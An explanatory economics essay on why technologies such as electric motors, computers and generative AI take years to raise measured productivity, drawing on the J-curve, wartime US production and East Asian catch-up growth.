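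British factories electrified later than American ones, mainly because of the electricity supply. Britain had many small local suppliers, and Parliament did not set up a central board until 1926. The board built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. British productivity also grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before. David and Wright attribute this quick catch-up to Britain's ability to adopt a well-developed technology from abroad without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. If they are right, the American lag was partly a result of going first.

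Japan also relied on borrowed technology, and by 1930 its factories had switched to electric power more fully than American ones. Many small Japanese workshops had never owned a steam engine, so they had little old equipment to write off and mechanised for the first time with small electric motors. Japan's manufacturing productivity grew by 4.3% a year in the 1920s, about twice the rate of the decades before and after, although an older set of estimates shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the surrounding years.

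The size of the benefit varied more than its timing. Real wage costs in manufacturing rose at almost the same rate in Britain and the United States between 1913 and 1924, so expensive labour alone cannot explain the American surge. David and Wright point to American firms' long experience of high wages and to the supply of high-school graduates, who could learn a succession of new routines. Britain's apprenticeships were in decline, and no comparable schooling had replaced them. British manufacturers also faced an overvalued pound and shrinking export markets in the 1920s, so it is hard to say how much schooling mattered. British factories caught up in the use of electric power between 1929 and 1937, but their productivity still grew far more slowly than American factories' had in the 1920s.

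## Computers and the delayed rise in productivity

In the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Stand-Up Economist, *Solow's computer age quote*). The remark was an aside in *We'd Better Watch Out* (Solow, 1987), his review of a book about American manufacturing. Computers had spread while productivity growth slowed, which economists named the Solow paradox. David adapted Solow's sentence when he imagined people in 1900 finding dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

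### American productivity growth since 1947

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 in American businesses outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*. The figures for 1973 to 1995 average about 1.4% a year. This slowdown raised the time output per hour would take to double from about 25 years to about 50.

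Productivity growth then roughly doubled. It averaged 3.1% a year from 1996 to 2004, with a peak of 4.3% in 2002, before slowing to an average of 1.4% from 2005 to 2018, based on the yearly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth*. Growth has been faster this decade. Goldman Sachs' *What is the US economy's potential growth rate* puts it at about 2% a year over the last five years, close to the 2.1% average for 1947 to 2019 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*.

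The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* divides growth among its sources, using slightly different periods. All figures are percentages a year, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Period | From total factor productivity | From more capital per hour | From a more skilled workforce | Total labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
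| 1948–60 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1960–73 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 1973–81 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1981–97 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 2005–18 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Labour productivity growth was 1.6 percentage points higher in 1997–2005 than in 1981–97. Total factor productivity accounted for 1.0 point of the increase and extra capital for 0.6. More than a third of the increase therefore came from giving workers more equipment, which raises output per hour even if nobody uses the equipment in a new way.

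People were slow to notice the surge. Around 1997, Left Business Observer reported that the expansion then under way had the weakest productivity growth of any since 1947. Later figures showed productivity growth of 2.1% in 1996 and 1.9% in 1997, already well above the average for the previous two decades. In 1999, David and Wright were still looking for signs that faster growth lay ahead. Anyone who uses current statistics to time a technology's effects should allow a few years for this delay alone.

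### Four explanations for the delay

The simplest explanation for the delay is that there were too few computers. The New York Review of Books reported that one American worker in four used a computer in mid-1987 and one in two about a decade later. This fits the start of the surge well, and it resembles electrification, where productivity growth sped up once electric motors supplied about half of factory power. But it doesn't explain why the surge ended, since productivity growth stalled in the mid-2000s, just before the iPhone gave millions of people a pocket-sized computer (Fortune, 2023).

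A second explanation is that productivity did rise but the statistics missed it. Statisticians can count bank transactions more easily than they can measure the convenience of making one at midnight, and much of what computers improved was similarly hard to measure. But mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the error grows. If statisticians always miss the same fraction of output, measured productivity is too low every year but grows at the right rate.

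Economists revived this argument when growth slowed again after 2004. In Goldman Sachs' *The Productivity Paradox*, the bank's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, argued that American productivity was probably better than measured. In the accompanying report, he hypothesized that measurement error in the information technology sector was growing. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, replied in the same report that people were using much the same computers and software as ten years earlier, so slow growth was no surprise.

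The size of the missing output is a problem for Hatzius's argument. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) calculate that American GDP at the end of 2017 would have been $3.46 trillion, or 17%, higher if total factor productivity had kept growing after 2004 at its 1995–2004 rate. They cite Syverson's earlier finding that unmeasured quality and free digital goods are probably too small to explain the slowdown.

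The third explanation is slow reorganisation, as in the factories that bolted electric motors onto old shafts. The fourth is that gains were real but confined to a few industries. The economist Arnold Harberger compared broad productivity growth to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, and scattered growth to mushrooms, which pop up here and there. He found that American growth in the 1970s and 1980s was mushroom-like. David and Wright applied his distinction to manufacturing in the 1920s and found yeast-like growth. Scattered gains can coexist with weak national growth for a long time, because an industry that produces 2% of output adds only 0.1 percentage points to national growth if its productivity rises by 5% a year.

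Several of these explanations could be true at once. The slow-reorganisation explanation gives the most specific prediction, that computers should bring the largest gains to firms that changed how they worked.

### What came with the computers

A 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang found that each dollar of a company's computer capital was associated with as much as $11.80 of stock-market value. Computers that any rival can buy should add only about as much value as they cost. The usual interpretation is that investors were also paying for things that came with the computers but did not appear on balance sheets, such as retrained staff and redesigned procedures.

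The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about $4 and a 95% range of roughly $4 to $20. It is also not enough by itself to show that reorganisation created the value. Well-run companies may buy more computers and be worth more for other reasons, and share prices can be wrong.

Estimates based on spending are much lower. Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, calculated in July 2026 that each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of complementary investment. About two thirds of that went on software and databases and the rest on reorganising labour, according to a Chinese account of her note, Zhao's *The Time Lag from Innovation to Productivity Boom*. Reorganisation itself therefore cost about 57 cents per dollar of hardware, far below the roughly $10 of hidden assets that the stock-market estimate implies.

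Peng's comparison of industries, reported in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026), is more direct evidence for the reorganisation view. The industries that gained most from computers were those that invested most in redesigning work. Adopting early or spending heavily on hardware mattered less. Spending on reorganisation did not pick up until the mid-1990s, which would explain much of the delay.

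### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also distort productivity statistics. The labour spent redesigning a business counts as an input, but the know-how it produces does not count as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms build the know-how and too high later, when the know-how helps to produce goods but is not counted as an input. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

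A hypothetical firm has 100 workers and a measured output of 100 a year, leaving aside its other inputs. For two years, 10 of the workers stop making products to rewrite procedures and train colleagues to use a new computer system. In the third year they go back to making products. By then the firm has given up 20 in output to build know-how, and if that know-how earns a 10% return, annual output rises to 102.

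| | Workers making products | Workers building know-how | Measured output | True output | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Year 3 onward | 100 | 0 | 102 | 102 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

In years 1 and 2 the firm also produces know-how worth 10 a year, so its true output is still 100. From year 3 its true inputs are 100 workers plus the services of the know-how, worth 2, so true productivity is still 1 (102/102). Measured productivity falls by 10%, then rises by 13% in year 3, to 2% above where it started.

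The firm in this example earned only a normal return on its spending on the computer system, yet its measured productivity still dipped and then rose in a J-curve. A J-curve therefore doesn't prove that a technology has made an economy more efficient. Efficiency has improved only if the later gains exceed a normal return on everything the firm spent, including the hidden part.

The same reasoning works for growth rates in a whole economy. The standard calculation is

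g_Y = s × g_K + (1 − s) × g_N + g_A

Here g_Y is the growth of measured output, g_K the growth of capital, g_N the growth of labour and *s* capital's share of income. Measured total factor productivity growth, g_A, is the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour does not explain.

Now suppose that firms also produce know-how worth a fraction *u* of measured output, and that this hidden investment grows at the rate g_I. True output growth then includes an extra u × g_I. The know-how belongs to the firms' owners, so capital's share of income also rises by *u*. If the stock of know-how grows as fast as other capital, the full calculation is

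g_Y + u × g_I = (s + u) × g_K + (1 − s) × g_N + g_A*

where g_A* is true total factor productivity growth. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

g_A* − g_A = u × (g_I − g_K)

The error in official figures for productivity growth depends on how much faster or slower firms' investment in know-how grows than the stock of capital. When a technology is new, investment grows faster than the stock, and the figures understate productivity growth. Once investment grows more slowly than the stock, they overstate it. When the two grow at the same rate, there is no error, however large the uncounted investment is.

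Suppose software investment is 2% of output and each dollar of it comes with nine dollars of hidden investment, so that *u* is 18%. If investment grows by 10% a year and the stock by 5%, measured productivity growth is 0.9 percentage points too low. If investment growth then falls to 3% while the stock still grows by 5%, measured productivity growth is about 0.4 points too high.

### How well the J-curve fits the computer age

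Brynjolfsson and colleagues first tried their method on research and development. They compared American companies' stock-market value with their assets and research spending from 1961 to 2017, and found that each dollar of research capital was associated with two to three dollars of market value. As the formula predicts for a mature type of investment, correcting for these hidden assets hardly changed measured productivity, because research spending had grown steadily for decades.

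Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no comparable company data for computers, so they borrowed the 2002 estimate and assumed about $10 of value per dollar invested. On that assumption, true productivity was 18.2% above the official level at the start of 2017 after adjusting for software, and 4.4% above it at the end of 2016 after adjusting for hardware. These large corrections depend on one uncertain number. They later revised the combined figures down, from 15.9% to 11.3% for the end of 2004 and from 22% to 15.9% for the end of 2017. Their 2021 article keeps the revised figure for 2017.

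The paper's estimates do not support the story, often told about computers, of a single J with a dip in the 1970s and 1980s and a rise after 1995. The gap between official and corrected productivity became noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark, so hidden investment cannot explain much of the slowdown he was writing about. Nor did official figures overstate growth during the surge. In the 2018 version, they understated it most at the end of the 1990s, by about 1.6 points a year for software alone, because companies were investing so fast.

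The J-curve does not explain the slowdown after 2004 either, as the paper acknowledges. In the same version, official total factor productivity growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, while the corrected rate fell from 2.53% to 0.85%. The correction therefore increases the slowdown from 1.23 to 1.68 percentage points. It assumes that each dollar of computer investment came with the same amount of hidden investment throughout. If the hidden amount rose over time, the corrected slowdown would be smaller.

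### Goldman Sachs's estimate of the lag

Peng's note of 1 July 2026 estimates the length of the delay by comparing how productivity growth changed in different industries after they raised their investment in information and communications technology (ICT). For each rise of one percentage point in ICT investment's share of the capital stock, productivity growth was slightly lower for the first four years and roughly flat for the next four. A statistically significant gain appeared only in about the eighth year, and the effect peaked at about 0.6 percentage points around the twelfth.

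The dip and the later gain fit a J-curve, but Peng gives two other causes of the delay. Semiconductors and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive until competition increased in the 1990s, and the internet and mobile phones were of limited use until enough people had them. Even a firm that had reorganised perfectly in 1985 would have faced both problems.

The timing of the national surge also makes the twelve-year figure uncertain. For industries that invested heavily in 1985, the twelfth year was 1997, just as American productivity was accelerating. If something else helped computer-heavy industries in the late 1990s, such as cheaper chips or a strong economy, its effect could look like a delayed result of investment in the 1980s.

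Peng counts about 15 years from the personal computer's commercial launch in 1981 to the acceleration in productivity. The count could start much earlier, because in one sample about 40% of businesses had already invested in computers by 1977. Lichtenberg applies the industry estimates to AI by treating ChatGPT's launch in 2022 as the equivalent of 1981, which puts the first clear gains around 2030 and the peak around 2034. Those dates assume that AI needs as much reorganisation as computers did and that firms reorganise no faster.

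### Objections, and what would count as evidence against the J-curve

The surge lasted only about a decade, which is disappointing for a technology often compared to electricity. Growth slowed in other countries too. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Still, a temporary surge can leave a permanent gain. Nine years of growth at 3.1% instead of 1.4% leave output per hour about 16% higher than it would have been. A temporary surge with a lasting gain is roughly what we would expect if reorganising around computers was a one-time improvement.

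Another objection is that much of the surge came from making computers. Chips improved very quickly in the 1990s, and statisticians count a more powerful machine as more output. An industry that produces 2% of output and raises its productivity by 25% a year adds half a percentage point to national growth, even if its customers gain nothing from the machines. These gains don't require users to reorganise, and they fade when chip improvement slows, so they are poor evidence for the J-curve.

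The most serious problem with the theory is that it predicts low productivity at first, which makes it hard to refute early on. Growth would be weak if firms were building valuable know-how, but also if the technology were not much use. In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that AI could have depressed measured output enough to explain the whole shortfall in American growth in 2017 if each dollar of AI investment came with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. They considered this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, and their revised paper describes the effect as small but growing. The same ambiguity affects the more recent claim that AI is now leaving this early period of low productivity.

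It is unclear whether measurement errors make productivity growth look too low or too high. Goldman Sachs economists, cited in Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say*, argue that companies record spending on AI-related reorganisation as a cost, which hides productivity gains. Nomura and Tatsumi (2026), in *AI Deployment and Productivity*, point out that statisticians may undercount the consultants, engineers and integration services that firms use to install AI, which would make measured productivity growth too high.

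The J-curve explanation is testable. When investment in a technology stops growing faster than the existing stock, official figures should stop understating productivity growth and start to overstate it. If measured growth stayed weak for years afterwards, hidden investment could no longer explain the weakness. Computer hardware has already come close to this test. Investment in it slowed after the dot-com bust, and by 2016, on the paper's estimates, hardware was adding about 0.2 percentage points a year to measured growth, yet measured growth was still poor. Software investment was still growing fast enough to lower measured growth by more than that, so the case for a large delayed payoff now depends mainly on software.

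Comparing firms would be a better test, because it does not depend on what else is happening in the economy. If Peng's lags are right, firms that spent heavily on reorganisation should be more productive eight to twelve years later than firms that bought similar technology but reorganised little. If they were not, the J-curve's main assumption, that this hidden spending creates a valuable asset, would be wrong.

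## The fastest economic changes on record, in wartime America and East Asia

Electric motors and computers spread at the pace private firms chose, and many firms waited because the change was not yet profitable. During World War II the US government removed most reasons to wait. It paid suppliers their costs plus a fee, and the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency, invested $16 billion in factories and machinery, equal to 17% of a year's pre-war GDP. VoxEU's *Ramping up ventilator production*, a column on wartime lessons for the pandemic, puts this at roughly two thirds of wartime capital investment. Little of the remaining delay came from weak demand or scarce money.

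### American output from 1940 to 1945

The table gives rounded official figures for defence spending and GDP. Defence spending is for fiscal years, which ended in June. Gross tons measure a ship's internal volume.

| Year | Military aircraft built | Merchant ships built (million gross tons) | Defence spending (% of GDP) | Real GDP growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,086 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 1.0 | 6 | 18 |
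| 1942 | 47,836 | 5.5 | 17 | 19 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 11.4 | 36 | 17 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 9.3 | 37 | 8 |
| 1945 | 46,001 | 5.8 | 37 | −1 |

Aircraft output grew 16-fold between 1940 and 1944. That averages one doubling a year, but growth slowed sharply, from more than a tripling in 1941 to only 12% in 1944. Merchant shipbuilding grew more than 20-fold between 1940 and 1943, an average of one doubling every eight months. The whole economy nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944, growing by about 14% a year.

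These were mostly goods that engineers already knew how to make. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018) points out that before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, engineers had finished designing every aircraft that saw significant use in the war. American yards built 2,710 Liberty ships, cargo vessels based on a British design of 1879. Both industries also started small. Transport equipment other than cars rose from 2.2% of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7% in 1944.

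Part of the growth in GDP was recovery from the Depression. Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate*, puts unemployment at 11.3% in 1939, with another 5.9% of the labour force in federal relief jobs. By 1944 unemployment was 1.2% and the relief jobs were gone. Manufacturing output had already doubled between 1938 and 1941, according to Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023). Only an economy with a similar number of people out of work could repeat that part of the growth.

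The wartime growth rates are also less certain than they look. Nobody could observe a market price for a bomber, so government statisticians assumed that munitions prices were flat. If prices rose, the official figures overstate real growth.

### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, is a good example of what took time, because Ford had money, experience and a finished design. Consolidated Aircraft was already building the bomber, the B-24, in San Diego. A Ford executive who visited that factory compared its methods to a tailor cutting and fitting a suit. Ford proposed to build the plane on an assembly line, like a car.

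The government wanted Ford to make only parts, but Ford insisted on building whole bombers and promised 500 a month from April 1942. Officials were sceptical because conversion took around 18 months in most industries. Ford took more than three years to get from breaking ground in the spring of 1941 to making about one bomber an hour in the summer of 1944.

Constructing the building took little of that time. According to the Ann Arbor District Library, Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941 and dedicated the plant less than two months later. Workers poured the last concrete for its airfield that December.

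Tooling took much longer. About 900 people worked day and night to design it, and the plant needed more than 30,000 metal-stamping dies, as many as Ford would need for eight or nine changes of car model. Consolidated's drawings were incomplete and inconsistent, since skilled workers had filled the gaps from memory. Ford redrew the plane, turning about 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000.

The military then kept changing the plane's design. An assembly line depends on a fixed design, and the Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* notes that each change meant slow and expensive alterations to the line. Ford eventually refused further changes. Crews flew thousands of finished aircraft straight to modification centres, where workers ripped out and replaced new equipment. In one case they spent 8,000 hours modifying a plane that had taken 9,000 hours to build.

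Labour was another constraint. The plant employed 42,331 people at its peak, most of them new to aircraft work, and training never stopped. It stood in farmland with little housing, about 30 miles from Detroit, and the government was rationing the petrol and tyres that people needed to commute.

Established bomber manufacturers grew much faster. VoxEU reports that they built more than 11,000 bombers before Ford reached its promised rate, more than Ford built in the entire war. In 1942 alone they roughly doubled their workforce and nearly tripled their floor space. Willow Run eventually worked very well, but Ford, despite its ample resources, took twice as long as officials had expected to apply its own methods to an unfamiliar product.

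### Metals, rubber and priorities

New factories could not produce anything without materials, and supplies of some materials grew much more slowly than the number of factories that needed them. Rockoff reports that magnesium output rose 72-fold and aluminium output 6.9-fold during the war. Steel output peaked in March 1944 at only about 1.8 times the 1939 level. Ships, tanks, guns and the new factories all needed steel, and much of it had to be diverted from civilian industry. Carmakers had used 18% of the country's steel and 80% of its rubber in 1939, and the government stopped car production in February 1942.

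Planners also had a poor idea of what they needed. Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* describes a military board that estimated the copper needs of a four-million-man army at 25,000 tons for two years. The true figure was nearly a million tons.

The War Production Board, which oversaw the effort, first rationed materials by giving each contract a priority rating. Large manufacturers could pass their ratings on to subcontractors, and they tended to use the highest rating they could justify. Soon a large share of orders had top priority. The board created higher ratings, and the same thing happened. Contemporaries called this "priorities inflation". The system failed because it ranked orders without limiting their number, so manufacturers could still tie up scarce metal in more work than they could finish.

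The board announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, in late 1942. It gave each purchasing agency an allotment of steel, copper and aluminium, and an agency could sign a contract only if its allotment covered the metal needed. A column in Project Syndicate credits this plan with the output of about 90,000 planes a year in 1943 and 1944.

Rockoff doubts that the plan achieved much. Aluminium output had more than quadrupled between January 1941 and its peak in 1943, and he finds that the shortage was over by the time the plan took effect. The military soon cut aircraft production because it was short of pilots. He argues that money was the main cause of the expansion, which people at the time called a second gold rush, and that most of the planning agencies started too late to matter much. His dates are strong evidence that the plan did not cause the growth in aluminium output,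 but weaker evidence that it was useless, because its purpose was to divide up the metal, not to produce more.

Japan had cut off nearly all US imports of natural rubber by April 1942, and synthetic rubber did not make up for them until 1944. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, but officials first had to choose a type, and a patent dispute caused further delay. A government committee chose one in September 1942, and Standard Oil had a plant making a key ingredient by May 1943. A pipeline from Texas to the East took less time because there was less to decide. The government awarded contracts in July 1942, and oil was flowing by February 1943.

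### Did the war make factories more productive?

Output can grow quickly even if factories become less efficient, provided they use enough extra labour and capital. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, applies the standard growth calculation to manufacturing, with a weight of 0.3 on capital and 0.7 on labour. From 1941 to 1948, output grew by 1.98% a year, capital by 6.75% and labour by 1.94%. Total factor productivity growth was therefore 1.98 − 0.3 × 6.75 − 0.7 × 1.94, or about −1.4% a year, compared with about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. Productivity fell fastest during the war. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that it fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, which would leave it nearly a fifth lower.

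Field's main explanation is that factories suddenly had to make unfamiliar products. Shortages made this worse, because firms hoarded materials and production lines stopped and started. The wartime estimate depends on uncertain prices for munitions, but the comparison of 1941 with 1948 largely avoids this problem, since both were years of mostly civilian production. The size of the decline between those two years depends on how he counts capital. His 2018 paper left out government-owned factories and found a decline of only 0.55% a year.

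*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) finds the opposite in aircraft plants. Manufacturers had to report each month how many hours of work had gone into the last plane of each model they delivered. Between early 1942 and the peak, the industry's hours of work and floor space each grew about 2.5-fold while the number of planes grew about 3.5-fold, so productivity rose by roughly 40%.

Economists have long taken such figures as evidence that workers learn by doing. But the military also gave more orders to plants that were already productive, so high output could be a result of high productivity rather than its cause. Ilzetzki avoids this problem by predicting each plant's orders from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. Demand for fighters rose in 1943, for example, because bombers flying without escorts were suffering heavy losses, which had nothing to do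 with the efficiency of any one fighter plant.

When demand for a plant's aircraft rose by 1%, its productivity rose by about a third of a percent within a year. Total factor productivity rose twice as much in plants that had been running their equipment hardest at the start of the war as in other plants. Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity. A plant already near its limit has to find a better method to meet a new order, because it has no idle machines to run longer. These plants moved from building planes by hand to production lines, sent more work to subcontractors and did more to keep absenteeism down.

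Field and Ilzetzki can both be right because they compare different things. Ilzetzki follows the same model in the same plant, while Field's figures include the productivity lost in switching from one product to another. Suppose a factory makes $100 of cars per worker each day. It converts to bombers, and each worker at first produces only $50 of output a day. Over the next two years that rises by 40%, to $70. Productivity on the bomber line has risen quickly, but the factory is still 30% less productive than before it converted. Field makes a similar point with two bombers, the B-24 and its successor, the B-29. The cost of each model fell as production went on, but a B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24 on average. Costs could therefore fall at almost every moment without productivity being higher at the end.

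Ilzetzki's statistical method also removes anything that affected all plants in the same month, so shortages that made every plant 10% less productive would not change his estimates of the effect of demand. His data cover only work done in the factories, so they exclude the hours that modification centres spent rebuilding finished planes.

Together, the two findings suggest that learning is fast once a product is settled and that changing products is expensive. Most of the learning was specific to products that the United States stopped making in 1945, so Field thinks it did little for postwar productivity.

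### Catch-up growth in East Asia

Wartime growth lasted about five years and ended when war orders stopped. The fastest sustained peacetime growth in large economies took place in East Asia. At a constant growth rate *g*, an economy doubles in ln(2)/ln(1 + g) years, which gives the following approximate figures.

| Economy and period | GDP growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1780–1830 | 1.5% | 47 years |
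| Japan, 1960s | 10% | 7 years |
| South Korea, mid-1960s to mid-1970s | 10% | 7 years |
| China, 2002–2011 | 10.7% | 7 years |
| United States, 1939–1944 | 14% | 5 years |

China's rate is the official one, which some economists consider too high. Most of Britain's growth came from a rising population. Output per person probably grew by no more than about 0.5% a year, and at that rate it would double in about 140 years. Britain was the first country to industrialise, so its manufacturers had to invent the machines, find out which were profitable and work out how to run a factory.

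Japan, South Korea and China could skip most of that. Their firms bought machines that already worked, licensed designs and hired or trained engineers who had used them. South Korea had no large modern steelworks when it began building one at Pohang in 1970. Japanese steelmakers supplied equipment and advice, and the works opened in 1973. The planners already knew how a steelworks should be laid out, what it would cost and that its product would sell. American factory owners in 1900 had no comparable model for an electric factory.

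East Asian countries also had to reorganise. Tens of millions of people left farms for factories and cities, and governments and firms invested a very large share of national income. Economists disagree about how much of the growth came from this investment and how much from better technology. But when people know what they are aiming for, reorganisation on that scale can evidently happen faster than it did in Britain.

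Growth by copying ends when there is little left to copy. If a country's income per person is a fifth of the leader's and grows by 10% a year while the leader's grows by 2%, it catches up in ln(5)/(ln(1.10) − ln(1.02)) years, or about 21. Real economies slow down before they catch up. Japan's income per person rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1950 to about two thirds in 1973, and its growth then fell by more than half.

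### The limits these cases suggest

Output of a known product has doubled at least once a year on average, over three or four years, when a government would pay almost any price and the industry began as a small part of the economy. Some models project doubling times of a year or less for robots, and wartime shipbuilding shows that a single industry can grow that fast. No large economy has come close to that rate, and the few countries with comparable growth are tiny ones that struck oil, such as Guyana, where GDP rose by more than 60% in 2022 as offshore fields increased production. Large economies have grown by at most about 14% a year for five years, starting from high unemployment, or about 10% a year for a decade or more when there was a richer country to copy.

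A new technology could break these records, because they are not physical limits. Wartime production is a reasonable guide to how fast companies could build more data centres and chips, which are known products, and to the likelihood that some scarce input will hold up the rest. It is a weaker guide to how fast firms could reorganise around AI. These firms are more like American factory owners in 1900, because there is no proven way to do it yet. AI could shorten some delays of the kind Ford faced, such as designing tools and redrawing parts, but it would have done much less about the shortages of steel and housing.

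## Generative AI in firms and in national statistics since 2022

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, came into wide public use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, many people and a growing share of firms use it, though most use it lightly. Its clearest economic effects so far come from building data centres. Economists still disagree about whether using AI has raised national productivity.

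### Users, revenue and firms

In August 2025, 55% of people and 37% of workers in the United States used generative AI (Rubinton and Patro, *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, 2026). By November, about 41% of individuals used it for work (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026).

Americans took up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming used a representative survey to estimate that nearly 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. About 20% of Americans used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and about 20% used a PC three years after IBM launched its model in 1981. The comparison is tilted in generative AI's favor, because an IBM PC cost at least $1,565, while ChatGPT was free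 to anyone with a phone or computer. It also doesn't account for how much each person used the technology.

The developers' revenue has also grown quickly. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so the figures are uncertain. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that the developers now account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output.

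Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely. In the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Other surveys give 58% to 78%, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese press account of a Federal Reserve paper.

Much of the gap comes from how the surveys weight responses. The Census figure gives a firm with five employees the same weight as one with 50,000, and most firms are small. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the same answers by employment, the share using AI rises from 18% to 32%. Differences in question wording and in which firms are surveyed also contribute to the gap. Some employees probably use a chatbot without their employer's knowledge, which would help explain why a larger share of workers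 than of firms report using AI.

### How fast firms are adopting AI

The Census Bureau's survey is the best source for the speed of adoption because the Bureau has asked a representative sample of firms the same question every two weeks since November 2025. The share of firms using AI rose from about 18% that month to about 22% in July 2026. If every firm will eventually use AI, the ceiling is 100%, and these two points are enough to fit the logistic curve.

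The logarithm ln(share / (ceiling − share)) rises by 0.25 in eight months, from −1.52 to −1.27, so *b* is about 0.38 a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% of firms takes 4.4/0.38, or about 12 years. By this measure, AI is spreading more slowly than hybrid corn did in Iowa (about 4 years) but more than twice as fast as electric motors did in American factories (about 28 years). The curve would reach 90% of firms around 2035.

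Two points make a fragile estimate, as small changes to the inputs show.

| Assumption | *b* per year | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 18% to 22%, ceiling of 100% | 0.38 | 12 |
| Rounding hid a larger rise, 17.5% to 22.5% | 0.47 | 9 |
| Rounding hid a smaller rise, 18.5% to 21.5% | 0.28 | 16 |
| Each share is one point off, 19% to 21% | 0.19 | 23 |
| 18% to 22%, ceiling of 50% | 0.50 | 9 |

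An error of one percentage point is quite possible. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes the share as hovering between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May. The curve passes through 21% in mid-May, and a third data point supports it. TechInformed (2026), reporting on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the second-quarter share at just over 21%.

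The Census Bureau's earlier data on AI use are not directly comparable with its current series because the survey question changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve 2026), so a firm that uses AI only for marketing is more likely to say yes. Joining the two series would therefore overstate the growth in adoption.

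Growth rates within the old series are still informative. Allen finds that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. With a ceiling of 100%, growth that fast implies a *b* of at least ln(1.68), or 0.52, so adoption would rise from 10% to 90% in at most eight and a half years. This may be shorter than the 12-year estimate because adoption has slowed since then, or because the number of firms using AI in production was growing faster than the number using it anywhere. About 8 to 16 years is a fairer summary than 12, and even that range assumes that adoption follows a logistic path.

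Firms have become better at predicting their use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about that many were.

### How much adopters use it

A firm counts as an AI adopter even if only one employee asks a chatbot to draft advertisements. More than 40% of American workers use AI at work, but about 10% use it there every day, according to 金融界. Firms also tend to limit AI to a few functions, such as marketing, IT and human resources.

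*Firm Data on AI*, published in February 2026, is the largest survey of executives and found that 69% of the firms surveyed in four countries were using AI. Research teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia asked nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

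The economist Alex Imas summarises the findings on intensity of use in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review he updates as evidence arrives. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter of them did not use it at all. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in total, which is less than half a percentage point a year, and to cut employment by 0.7%.

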